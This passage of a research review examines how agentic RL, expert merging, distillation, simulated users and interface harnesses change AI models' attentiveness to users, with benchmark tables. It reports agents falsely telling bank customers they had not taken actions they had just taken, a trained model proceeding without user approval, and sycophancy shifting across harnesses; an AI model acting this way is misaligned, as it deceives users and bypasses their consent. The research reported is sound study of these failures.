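| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service with tools) | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |
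| IFBench (explicit instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-LCR (questions on long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts, with a penalty for wrong answers) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The merged model kept nearly all of the experts' skills. On six agentic coding tests, it scored an average of 1.6 points higher than the agentic expert, and it scored lower only on DeepSWE. It also beat the alignment expert on all five tests with scores for both. The large gain on τ³ Banking is encouraging because the task combines the two kinds of skill, since the model has to deal with a simulated customer and operate the bank's tools. The comparison doesn't include margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise.

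In the last two rows, the agentic expert is 11.7 points behind the alignment expert on long documents and 10.5 behind on facts. These gaps don't show that agentic training made the model worse, because the agentic expert never had the alignment expert's training in those skills. A model that hasn't learned to say "I don't know" will do badly on a test that penalises wrong answers, whether or not it has learned to use a terminal. To find a loss, one would need to compare the agentic expert's scores with its scores before RL began.

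The comparison also has no conversation score for any of the three models. Reflection AI could use its in-house conversation test to get them. Scoring the agentic expert before and after RL would show how agentic training affected its conversation, and scores for the alignment expert and the merged model would show the effect of merging.

The agentic run provides some evidence that models don't easily forget skills they aren't currently being trained on. For about a quarter of the run, Reflection AI trained only on maths, science and competitive programming, yet software engineering scores held steady. It then trained only on software engineering, and the other scores held steady too. The score on a web-search test rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before the run included any search tasks. However, all of these skills have answers that a program can check, as did the domains in which Zhu and colleagues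 found little interference from RL.

### Which expert answers in a mixed situation?

Because the system picks a teacher by type of task, a merged model could learn to behave like one expert when a prompt looks like code and like the other when it looks like chat. Reflection AI calls this "split-braining". It tested for this by hiding hard reasoning problems in conversational prompts, and reasoning performance did not drop significantly.

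The developers had more trouble bringing out behaviour associated with the alignment expert. The models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues that the task was the kind the alignment expert handled. Reflection AI concludes that some features tied to the agentic expert's prompts are "relatively deeply ingrained". Reasoning stayed intact even with the stronger cues.

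These ignored formatting requests are one of the few published hints that habits from agentic training can make a model less attentive to the user. The evidence is weak, because Reflection AI doesn't say how often this happened or whether the alignment expert alone would have ignored the same requests. Models also sometimes miss formatting requests in hard problems without any merging.

The test also put reasoning problems into chats, whereas the bookkeeper's case puts a little conversation into a coding session. In coding tasks, the agentic expert is the student's only teacher, even for its messages to the user. If the alignment expert is better at explaining a failed repair or asking about a date format, the student has to carry those skills over from other tasks. A developer could instead have the alignment expert supervise the messages in a coding session and the agentic expert supervise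 the tool calls, but one of them would still have to teach the student whether to send a message or make a call.

### When the short answers lose out

Smaller experiments can include the comparisons missing for Beam. Gao and colleagues trained experts in maths, code and instruction-following from the same 3-billion-parameter model, then tried several ways to combine them. The last column shows how much of the experts' average improvement over that model each method recovered.

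| Method | Maths | Code | Instructions | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 18.0 | 17.6 | 41.5 | 0% |
| Three separate experts | 24.2 | 21.7 | 51.1 | 100% |
| Joint RL on all three | 21.6 | 18.8 | 46.5 | 49% |
| Task arithmetic | 22.3 | 22.4 | 46.6 | 72% |
| Plain distillation | 21.3 | 19.3 | 43.6 | 36% |
| Balanced distillation | 22.4 | 21.7 | 49.6 | 83% |

Plain distillation did worst, and instruction-following suffered most. To test whether conflict between the teachers was the cause, Gao and colleagues had all three experts score every token the student wrote. The highest and lowest probabilities differed by a factor of more than 2.7 on only 0.6% of tokens. Leaving the tokens with the most disagreement out of training made the results slightly worse.

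The bigger problem was the difference in answer length between domains. Maths and code answers averaged about 10,500 tokens, and instruction-following answers averaged 409. Instruction-following made up 20% of the prompts but only 1% of the tokens, so it had little weight in a loss averaged over tokens. Weighting the three domains equally raised the instruction-following score from 43.6 to 47.5. The full method also shifts weight towards the domains where student and teacher still differ most, and uses the student's current probabilities for every update.

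This matters for conversation because chat replies are short and agentic sessions are long. Beam's distillation loss also averages over all tokens in a batch, so a 500-token reply to a user would count a hundredth as much as a 50,000-token coding session. Conversation could then suffer from the dilution described at the start, and reweighting the loss would fix this.

The finding about conflict may not carry over as well. Figures pooled across all tokens, like average gradients, could hide a disagreement about the one token that decides whether to ask the bookkeeper a question.

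Later work also makes the size of the problem uncertain. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same experts and found almost no difference between plain distillation, which averaged 31.36, and the balanced method of Gao and colleagues, which averaged 31.39. Both scored slightly higher than the separate experts, which averaged 31.10. One possible reason for the small difference between the methods is that Yang and colleagues used equal numbers of prompts from each domain and updated the model on four answers at a time, which gives short answers more weight whenever they land in a batch together.

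### Experts against joint training

If agentic skill and other skills interfere in shared weights, one model trained on everything should perform worse than separate experts. Xie and colleagues compared the two approaches on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using two sets of experts. One set covered maths, instruction-following and database queries through a tool, and the other was the three agents from the see-saw example. The table shows how much of the experts' improvement each method recovered, averaged over the four models. The last column shows the average change on tests of skills the experts hadn't trained on.

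| Method | Maths, instructions, databases | Three agents | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint RL | 97.8% | 99.4% | −1.1 points |
| Best weight merge | 96.6% | 87.9% | −2.7 points |
| SFT on the experts' successes | 96.8% | 97.2% | −3.6 points |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 97.4% | 97.5% | −2.5 points |

Joint RL came within about 2% of the experts on average, so sharing weights reduced performance very little. With the largest model, it did slightly better than the experts on both sets. The 3-billion-parameter Ministral model recovered only about 93%, which may mean that sharing weights hurts some models more. *To Mix or To Merge* also found that joint RL did well, but Gao and colleagues report only 49%. Joint RL's performance seems to depend a lot on its settings, so one poor joint run shouldn't count as proof that two skills are incompatible.

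The last column shows the effect on "other skills", which were maths, knowledge and instruction-following when the experts were all agents. Joint RL on the three agentic tasks raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on those tests by 2.1 points, while SFT on the agents' successful attempts lowered it by 2.0. On the smallest model, joint RL lowered the average by 1.2 points and SFT lowered it by 5.4. Among these merging studies, this comparison comes closest to isolating the side effects of agentic training, and it fits the earlier finding that imitation harms other skills more than RL does, although the tests didn't include conversation.

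Xie and colleagues also question whether on-policy distillation is worth the extra computing. It took about 15 times as much computing as SFT on the first set of experts and 23 times as much on the second, not counting the one-time computing used to collect the experts' attempts. SFT did well only after they tuned its learning rate and kept only successful attempts. Changing the learning rate alone moved its validation score by up to 11.3 points. When they repeated four published comparisons with this more careful SFT, distillation's advantage shrank in all four.

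That seems to contradict Reflection AI's finding that SFT alone fell short. Both findings could be right, because Beam is more than 60 times the size of the largest model in the study and handles much longer tasks. Success is easy to define for maths and databases, but a developer who wanted to keep only an expert's successful conversations would need some way to recognise them.

Yang and colleagues combined two of these methods. They first merged Gao and colleagues' three expert models by task arithmetic, which raised the average score from 24.9 to 31.5 without further training. They then used distillation, giving more weight to skills in which the student still scored below its teacher or had fallen below its own best score. This raised the average to 32.2, but the code score fell by 1.1 points even though code had received the most weight.

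They used scores to adjust the weights because a student can be as good as its teacher and still choose different words. In maths, the student's estimated score had reached its teacher's in 170 of the 200 training steps, though their token probabilities still differed. Training the student to imitate the teacher more closely may then bring no improvement. The same could happen in conversation, where two equally helpful replies may have almost no sentences in common. But the method needs an automatic score for each skill throughout training. The score for conversation would probably have to come from a judge model, which would need to identify when a question to the bookkeeper was worth asking.

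## The same weights under a different interface

Reflection AI checked Beam for split-braining, but an unmerged model can also treat people differently in different settings. If the interface makes a model less responsive, a developer may be able to reverse the change without retraining.

### Complaints that came from the software

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude's responses in Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API saw no change.

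- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. It reversed this on April 7, after users said that the agent seemed less intelligent.
- On March 26, it began clearing Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users found it forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
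- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. It removed the limits four days later, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

An agent that has lost its reasons for a decision is hard to correct, and an agent limited to 100 words has little room to mention a missing file. To a user, either problem would look like a worse model. Even Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug, partly because it was hard to reproduce.

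### Holding a conversation through a tool

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, changed the interface while keeping the weights fixed. In their method, Tool-Mediated Interaction (TMI), the model talks to people by calling a tool. For example, when it negotiates a price, it makes an offer by calling a tool named `interact` and receives the seller's answer as the tool's result. This gives the conversation the same format as an agent's session.

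Let $a_t$ be what the model says or does at step $t$, $r_t$ its reasoning beforehand, and $o_{t+1}$ the other party's response. The transcript $C_t$ that the model reads grows in one of two ways:

$$C_{t+1}^{\text{chat}} = C_t^{\text{chat}} \oplus \text{Assistant}(a_t) \oplus \text{User}(o_{t+1}),$$

$$C_{t+1}^{\text{TMI}} = C_t^{\text{TMI}} \oplus \text{Assistant}(r_t, \text{Call}(a_t)) \oplus \text{ToolResult}(o_{t+1}),$$

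where $\oplus$ adds messages to the end. In ordinary dialogue with thinking, the model reasons before each reply, but that reasoning is missing from the transcript the next time. In TMI it stays.

Chen and colleagues used four environments. In Sotopia-Hard, the model pursues a private goal in a social situation. In ESC-Eval, it gives emotional support. In the third, it tries to persuade someone to donate part of a $2 payment to charity, and in the fourth, it tries to buy an item as cheaply as it can. Other language models played the people it talked to. A bargaining margin of 1 means the buyer paid its target price, and 0 means it paid the midpoint between the two sides' targets or made no deal. Two models each tried 871 assignments three times in each of three formats, for a total of 15,678 episodes.

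| Model and format | Social goal | Support preference | Donation | Bargaining margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash, chat without thinking | 7.92 | 1.47 | $0.63 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, chat with thinking | 8.19 | 1.69 | $0.68 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, chat with earlier thinking kept | 8.01 | 1.61 | $0.67 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, TMI | 8.66 | 1.90 | $0.76 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, chat without thinking | 8.02 | 1.50 | $0.66 | 0.16 |
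| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, chat with thinking | 8.09 | 1.72 | $0.67 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, TMI | 8.41 | 1.92 | $0.69 | 0.51 |

TMI did best on every measure, although DeepSeek's extra two cents in donations are within the variation between repeats. With TMI, the models also used 42.0% to 81.5% fewer reasoning tokens per decision than in chat with thinking.

### Is it the format or the memory?

TMI changes the message format and also keeps the model's earlier reasoning. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues ran another 2,613 episodes in which Qwen kept its earlier reasoning in ordinary dialogue. Its bargaining margin rose slightly, but its other three scores fell slightly. TMI beat this setup on all four measures, so keeping the reasoning can't explain the gains by itself.

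The experiment did not test tool calls with the earlier reasoning removed. On social goals, keeping that reasoning in the chat format lowered the score by 0.18, and then switching to tool calls raised it by 0.65. The tool-call format might have produced that gain alone, or the gain might have depended on keeping the reasoning. Other work suggests that keeping the reasoning helps during tool use. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that it improved reasoning models' scores on multi-turn tool calling by about 2% to 5%, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports consistent gains on agent benchmarks.

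Chen and colleagues could run the control only on Qwen, because DeepSeek's model drops earlier reasoning in ordinary chat. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an older version of this rule, which deletes earlier reasoning when a user message arrives but not when a tool result does. Some coding tools deliver tool results as user messages, so a model with the same weights can lose its reasoning at every step in one coding tool and keep it in another. DeepSeek-V4 keeps the reasoning throughout sessions with tools, according to a passage quoted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026).

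### Reaching a goal and attending to a person

Some of the changes under TMI look like better responsiveness. In three emotional support scenarios, the models asked a specific question and got new information in reply in 13 of 18 dialogues with TMI, compared with 2 of 18 in chat with thinking. In seven of the 13, the model's next reply used the answer to give concrete help, which never happened in chat with thinking. For example, when a job seeker turned out to have no experience in graphic design, DeepSeek suggested ways to build a portfolio. When freelance work seemed daunting to the job seeker, DeepSeek narrowed its advice to one small personal project.

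However, Chen and colleagues chose those three of the 331 scenarios because TMI had improved scores the most on them. The counts therefore illustrate what a success looked like but can't show how often TMI led to better questions.

Across all 331 scenarios, TMI reduced the share of replies that reflected the person's feelings by 8.1 percentage points in the last three turns and increased the share of suggestions in the final turn by 5.4 points. People who want advice would welcome this change, but perhaps not people who want to be heard. The automatic judge also rated both models as slightly less human. It gave every condition the same empathy score, so that score can't show whether the change made the replies better or worse.

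In the social scenarios, Qwen ended 77.9% of interactions itself under TMI, up from 52.4% in chat with thinking. DeepSeek ended 73.6%, up from 41.9%. Sometimes the model had reached its goal, and sometimes it had given up. Fewer conversations ran into the turn limit, which may be good, but if an agent leaves as soon as it reaches its goal, the bookkeeper has no chance to say that the dates are wrong.

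The gains in persuasion and bargaining are even weaker evidence. Buyers did better under TMI largely because they opened with lower offers, and what they saved came from the seller they were talking to. Donations rose among people to whom the chat version had, in at least one attempt, first mentioned a sum below $1. Where neither version mentioned such a sum, TMI raised one or two cents less than the chat version. Each episode ended at the first donation decision, so a small opening suggestion could become the final amount. Avoiding small opening suggestions is a useful tactic, but it doesn't require listening to the other person.

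The study therefore shows that the message format can make a model treat people better or worse. Real people might react differently from the simulated ones, especially to an agent that leaves early.

### How large are interface effects?

The largest reported difference in conversational behaviour comes from *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026). They had a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas talk to ChatGPT-4o in the ordinary app and through the API. The app referred the user to outside help 40 times as often as the API did, and the API showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and similar behaviour. With ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. Kirgis and colleagues had to assume that the app and the API ran the same model. The behaviour of one API endpoint reversed within two months, so an unannounced update could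 explain part of the gap.

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) avoided that problem by using four open-weight models. Each model served customers of a simulated bank in five harnesses, and the study ran 3,120 episodes in total. One Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy reviewed its actions, but 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules. For one of the DeepSeek models, the harness made no detectable difference. The evidence that the effect varies between models is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

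Huyut also found that in 26% of the 287 episodes with a rule violation, the agent told the customer it had not done what it had just done. The interface seems to encourage these false denials. The share was 41% in the harness where the model writes its list of actions and its message in a single reply. In several of these cases, the model noticed a mistake in its date arithmetic halfway through the message, after it had already ordered the withdrawal in the list above. The customer's second message was scripted and assumed a refusal, which may have led to some of the denials. Letting the model revise the list after writing the message might still prevent some of them.

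A harness can also change the kind of mistakes a model makes without changing how many it makes. In one group of cases in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), moving the model GLM from its usual harness to another lowered its rate of acting too early from 0.66 to 0.29 but raised its rate of failing to act at all from 0.01 to 0.37. Users would notice this change, but a benchmark that reported only success would not show it.

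A harness can have little effect on average but large effects on individual models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and in three harnesses, and found that the harness explained 0.5% of the variation in results. But in a harness that splits each question among several copies of the model, Claude Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points more sycophantic and Llama 4 became 18.8 points less sycophantic. That harness often left the multiple-choice options out of the copies' instructions, so it changed the question as well as the interface.

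### The 23 habits in AgentHabit

Models also have habits that persist when the interface stays the same. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or choosing a loan. For each task, every model had the same system prompt, simulated user and four tools, one of which let it ask the user a question.

Another model then labelled each transcript on 23 axes, which are questions about how the agent worked, each with a fixed list of answers. For example, the answers for "ask user timing" are that the agent asks the user before its first real answer, after it, both, or never. Three of the researchers and three language models had proposed 716 candidate axes after reading 408 earlier transcripts, and the team merged these into the final 23.

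| Category | What its axes record |
|---|---|
| Interaction with the user | when it asks questions; how it handles missing information; use of the user's circumstances; commentary between tool calls; how it presents a correction |
| Information and tools | when it searches; how often it searches; when it runs code; what it runs code for |
| Decisions and reasons | expressed certainty; whether it settles on one option; depth of reasons; visible sources |
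| Managing the task | conflicting requirements; visible planning; checking the first result; rechecking after feedback |
| What it delivers | completeness; keeping to earlier requirements; staying within the request; practical instructions; next steps; decorative symbols |

The axes describe behaviour without ranking it, but several correspond closely to parts of responsiveness. They also show that the weights matter. When Song and colleagues built each model's profile from half of the tasks, the closest profile from the other half belonged to the same model about 90% of the time. The models' descriptions of themselves were less reliable. In questionnaires, 91% of answers described the model as typically asking questions both before and after its first answer, but the models did this in only 16% of transcripts.

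The researchers next tried to change these habits through the system prompt. For each axis, they found the behaviour that a Gemma 4 model showed least often, then added one instruction to request it. The table gives the percentage of labels that recorded the behaviour.

| Rare behaviour | 31B, before | 31B, after | 12B, before | 12B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks questions before and after its first answer | 6.3 | 52.7 | 6.1 | 61.6 |
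| Uses decorative symbols throughout | 16.5 | 98.4 | 3.2 | 96.5 |
| Silently leaves out parts that need missing information | 1.6 | 11.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Restores a dropped requirement after a reminder | 7.2 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 8.5 |
| Leaves its main conclusion open | 2.2 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Average of all 23 | 3.6 | 23.0 | 3.3 | 21.5 |

A few large changes account for most of the average. In the larger model, the median change was only 5.8 points. The figures also understate how well the prompts worked, because they include transcripts where the measured behaviour couldn't occur. For example, a model can't restore a requirement after a reminder if the user never gives one.

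Asking questions was among the easiest habits to change. But the instruction was to ask in every task, so the experiment doesn't show that a prompt can make the model ask at the right time.

Finally, Song and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma on sessions by Claude Opus 5, the model whose profile was least like its own. They measured similarity as

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{23}\sum_{a=1}^{23} \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} \big|p_{a,k} - q_{a,k}\big|,$$

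where $p_{a,k}$ and $q_{a,k}$ are the shares of the two models' labels that give answer $k$ on axis $a$. Identical profiles score 1. Gemma's similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after SFT and 0.607 after DPO, and neither change was statistically significant.

The comparison is too uneven to show that prompts change habits and training doesn't. SFT made only 27 updates to a small adapter and DPO made 75, whereas Beam's agentic expert trained for weeks. Each prompt also targeted one behaviour, while the training had to shift all 23 at once to raise the score. The result does suggest that briefly imitating another model's agent sessions leaves most habits intact.

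### Two models in two interfaces

Comparing two agents that differ in both model and interface can't identify the effect of training. Suppose last year's model, in a chat window, asks about the date format in 60% of cases like the bookkeeper's. This year's model, in a coding tool, asks in 20%. The 40-point fall could have several causes, depending on two numbers that nobody measured:

| Possible explanation | Old model, chat | Old model, coding tool | New model, chat | New model, coding tool |
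|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the interface | 60% | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| Only the training | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Both together | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

In the first row, the new model asks 5 points less often than the old one in either interface, and both models ask 35 points less often in the coding tool than in chat. In the second, the interface makes no difference. In the third, the new model asks as often as the old one in chat, but its training has made it stop asking in the coding tool, which a test in the chat window would miss.

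The first and third cases might be reversible without retraining, since the new model still asks questions in chat. A developer could look for a system prompt or message format that gets it to ask them in the coding tool again, much as OpenAI's instructions in Codex made the model omit obstacles less often. In the second case, the new model doesn't ask in either interface, though it might in another.

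One model's result can't stand in for another's missing result, because *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that the direction of a harness's effect on coding tasks depends on the model. An interface can also create an apparent difference between models. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), when models called their tools through plain text, the wording of the prompt widened the gap between models in 10 of 12 comparisons. When they used their native tool format, every model called its tool every time, and none of the gaps widened.

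Chen and colleagues tested only finished models, so they can't say whether agentic training produced the gains from TMI. Running the same dialogues in both formats on checkpoints from before and after agentic training would give all four numbers. If the tool format helped only the later checkpoint, agentic training would have taught the model something useful in conversation that it doesn't use in the ordinary chat format.

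## Training agents with simulated users

Changing the interface can only elicit questions that a model can already ask. To teach an agent which questions are worth asking, a developer needs a user in the training episode who can answer them. An RL run needs far more conversations than people could take part in, so a second language model usually simulates the user.

### Someone to answer

The developer hides part of a task from the agent and gives the simulated user the full version, with instructions on how to behave. The simulated user can reveal a detail only when the agent asks for it, and it may stop answering, as an impatient person would. When the episode ends, the training system scores the result as usual.

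Reflection AI used a simulated user in 59% of Beam's general tool-use tasks. Some of these users followed a script, and others were models that disclosed details on request. The sessions averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls, and the agent earned a reward only if it met every criterion. The developers checked that the simulated user could never reveal the expected answer, because an agent could otherwise pass by asking for it.

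In the earlier example of the bookkeeper's export, three of six guesses passed and the two attempts that asked a question scored 0. With a simulated user, an attempt that asks can pass. Suppose the simulated bookkeeper knows that the accountant's program reads day-first dates. The agent runs the tests, sees that the date formats conflict, and asks which program reads the file. After the bookkeeper answers, the agent leaves the export unchanged and corrects the outdated test, and the hidden check passes.

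When a simulated user answers, both attempts that asked score 1, so five of the eight succeed. Under GRPO, each success gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each failure about −1.29, so the six guesses average −0.26. Asking is now 1.03 standard deviations above the average guess, the same margin by which it was below when no one answered.

A developer can also count the burden on the user. A simple reward would be

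$$R = S - \lambda q,$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $q$ is the number of questions and $\lambda$ is the price of each one. At a price of 0.1, asking about the date format earns 0.9, while a guess earns 0.5 on average. "Shall I run the tests now?" costs 0.1 and gains nothing. A question pays if it raises the chance of success by more than its price. But this formula charges the same for a question that takes five seconds to answer and one that sends the bookkeeper through last year's emails.

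### Sentences that never arrive

Simulated users tend to be cooperative and well informed, so an agent trained with them might do worse with people who explain less. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training with a less informative user would help. They left the simulated user unchanged but gave each sentence of its replies a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced with an "inaudible" marker before reaching the agent. The opening message always arrived intact, and the user didn't know what the agent had missed.

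They trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on the retail part of τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, which consists of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. The table shows the larger model's success rates after GRPO training, with complete replies and with 40% masking.

| Replies during training | ToolWOZ, complete | ToolWOZ, masked | τ²-bench, complete | τ²-bench, masked |
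|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.3 | 69.0 | 46.7 | 32.0 |
| Complete | 85.5 | 74.6 | 53.9 | 41.2 |
| 40% masked | 85.9 | 74.8 | 47.1 | 39.2 |

Training with masked replies didn't prepare the model for masked replies any better than training with complete ones did. Any gain from mixing levels of masking, or from raising the level gradually, was no larger than the variation between runs.

When Bao and colleagues added a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete, the agent asked five times as often after a masked turn, but its success on ToolWOZ hardly changed. They then copied 150 conversations at points where the agent seemed to have lost a necessary detail, and continued each one in several ways. Restoring the lost reply raised the reward by 11 points. A single request to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, while asking after every masked reply recovered 12%. A later audit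 found labelling errors, and in the 105 correctly labelled conversations a single request recovered 25%.

Training with complete replies also made the 4-billion-parameter model more likely to go ahead without seeing the user's approval, which bears on whether agentic training makes models less attentive. When masking removed the user's "yes" to a proposed change on τ²-bench, the untrained model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward checked only the final state of the shop's database, so the model got no separate reward for waiting for permission.

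This rare before-and-after measurement shows agentic RL making a model worse at consulting the user. It covers one small model on one benchmark, but the training included a simulated user throughout. Including a simulated user is therefore not enough to prevent the decline if the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent waits for the user's answer.

### Credit for a single turn

GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a useful question and a repeated failed search rise or fall together. Bao and colleagues propose State-Grouped Policy Optimization (STAGPO), which adds separate credit for individual turns:

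1. Before each action, the agent writes a note that the user can't see. It records what the task needs, what information is missing, and how the latest tool calls turned out.
2. The training system reduces the note to a key. On ToolWOZ, the key contains the type of booking, the next action, which details the agent knows, and the kind of result the last tool call gave. It leaves out the details themselves, so two attempts that know different dates can share a key.
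3. The system groups turns with the same key from different attempts at one task. It keeps a group if the turns come from at least three of the eight attempts.
4. It compares how well each attempt went on from that point, and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage.

If attempt $i$ ends at turn $T_i$ with reward $R_i$, the return from turn $t$ is $G_{i,t} = 0.95^{\,T_i - t} R_i$. The turn's advantage is then

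$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \text{clip}\left(\frac{G_{i,t} - \bar G}{\sigma},\, -3,\, 3\right),$$

where $A_i$ is the usual advantage, $\bar G$ is the group's average return and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the task. Clipping keeps the added credit between −3 and 3.

Suppose four of eight attempts at the export task succeed, which makes $\sigma$ 0.5 and the usual advantages +1 and −1. Three of the attempts have seen the failing test but don't know the right date format. The first asks and succeeds four turns later, for a return of 0.81. The second asks and succeeds eight turns later, for 0.66. The third guesses wrong and gets 0. The three returns average 0.49, so the three turns get advantages of +1.64, +1.34 and −1.99.

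The factor of 0.95 also slightly penalizes questions, because each extra turn reduces the return by 5%. If guesses succeed 96% of the time, even a question that guarantees success lowers the expected return when it adds a turn.

The notes don't have to be accurate for this to work, as long as attempts in the same situation produce the same key. In earlier experiments, Bao and colleagues rewarded the notes for accuracy, but that didn't improve success.

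The next table compares the two methods after training with 40% masking.

| Model and benchmark | GRPO, complete replies | STAGPO, complete replies | GRPO, masked | STAGPO, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, ToolWOZ | 78.7 | 84.1 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| 4B, ToolWOZ | 85.9 | 87.1 | 74.8 | 81.5 |
| 2B, τ²-bench | 34.4 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 40.6 |
| 4B, τ²-bench | 47.1 | 51.0 | 39.2 | 42.7 |

The benefit also carried over to users unlike those in training. After training only with complete replies, STAGPO scored 72.9 with the smaller model and 80.8 with the larger one on masked ToolWOZ conversations, compared with 63.7 and 74.6 for GRPO.

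Some of STAGPO's lead comes from an initial short round of fine-tuning on 33 of the model's own successful conversations. The GRPO models in the table were trained without this step. When GRPO starts the same way, the smaller model scores 39.6 on masked τ²-bench conversations, and STAGPO's lead there shrinks from 16.6 points to 1.0.

On masked ToolWOZ conversations, the same fine-tuning lowers GRPO's score from 72.0 to 62.5. STAGPO needs the fine-tuning and scores only 67.1 without it. Writing the notes without grouping the turns gave 60.1, so the grouping seems to matter after fine-tuning.

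The larger model's results come from single training runs. Its τ²-bench scores cover 34 tasks for GRPO and 24 for STAGPO. Bao and colleagues note that someone has to design the key for each domain, and that real people don't mark what they leave out. They haven't tested the method with human users.

### Learning what to ask and when to stop

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) studied clarifying questions in a simpler setting without tools. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model questioned a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote its own description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of removed details it recovered.

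A patient user answered every question. An impatient one stopped after $p$ questions, where $p$ was drawn at random from

$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

and $B$ was the maximum number of questions. With a maximum of ten, the user had a 35% chance of stopping by the fifth question.

Training with the patient user improved the model's questions. When it had to ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% after, so training hadn't made it better at guessing.

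When the trained models could choose whether to continue, they usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. This is probably because the number of questions was always fixed during training, so the models were never rewarded for stopping at the right time. Training with impatient users didn't clearly help. With an impatient user and required questions, the version trained with impatient users recovered 65.9%, while the version trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

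Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to ask questions about software problems. It asks them all at once, before a separate coding model begins work, and GPT-5 plays a user who has the full problem report. Running the coding model for every set of questions would have cost too much, so the reward is the average of four other scores:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{varied}} + r_{\text{answerable}} + r_{\text{relevant}}\right).$$

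The scores measure whether the questions avoid repeating what is already in the request, whether they differ from one another and from those on other problems, whether the user could answer them, and whether they are about information that tends to help with repairs. A set of questions that scores too low on either of the first two measures gets no reward.

The coding model solved 22.4% of 250 problems from vague reports without asking anything, and 41.6% from the full reports. When it had the vague reports, it solved 35.6% with GPT-5's questions and 36.8% with CLARITI's. That is a difference of only three problems, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per problem, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. CLARITI recovered three-quarters of the loss from the missing information.

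Without the score for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. That change seems too small to explain such a large drop, though the result suggests questions the user can't answer are nearly useless, or even harmful because they clutter the coding model's instructions.

CLARITI has its own weights, so training it to generate questions can't interfere with the coding model's skills. But it generates them only before the work starts, so they couldn't address a conflict over date formats that first appears in a test result.

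An agent can sometimes spare the user a question by looking up the answer. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants to change an order but can't remember its number or the email address on the account. The untrained agent asks for them sixteen times. The trained agent uses the customer's name and postcode to find the account, then the order. On 25 retail tasks from τ²-bench, training raised the success rate from 12–13% to 32–34%, and the agent asked about 1.3 fewer questions per conversation. Here too, the model learned what to ask more readily than it learned when to stop.

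### Asking too much

Beam, by contrast, asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation, which Reflection AI countered with two graders. The company weighted each type of fault by how well the grader's verdicts matched human labels, then multiplied the preference reward by the resulting factors. For example, with invented factors of 0.7 for a needless question and 0.5 for a withheld answer, the reward for a reply with both faults would fall from 0.8 to 0.28.

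Reflection AI reports that the penalties reduced unnecessary questions, but it gives no rates from before or after. The episode is still good evidence that interference can run both ways. An agent can learn not to ask questions if no one answers them in training, while one rewarded for asking can keep doing so in conversations where questions don't help. The graders' success suggests that the two skills can coexist if the model also learns when a question is out of place.

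The repair could push the model back towards guessing if the graders are too strict about questions. In the helpfulness training that used these graders, every conversation stopped after the model's first reply, so even a good question never got an answer. The graders had to decide from that reply alone whether the question was necessary. Reflection AI doesn't report whether Beam still asks necessary questions as often as it did before the repair.

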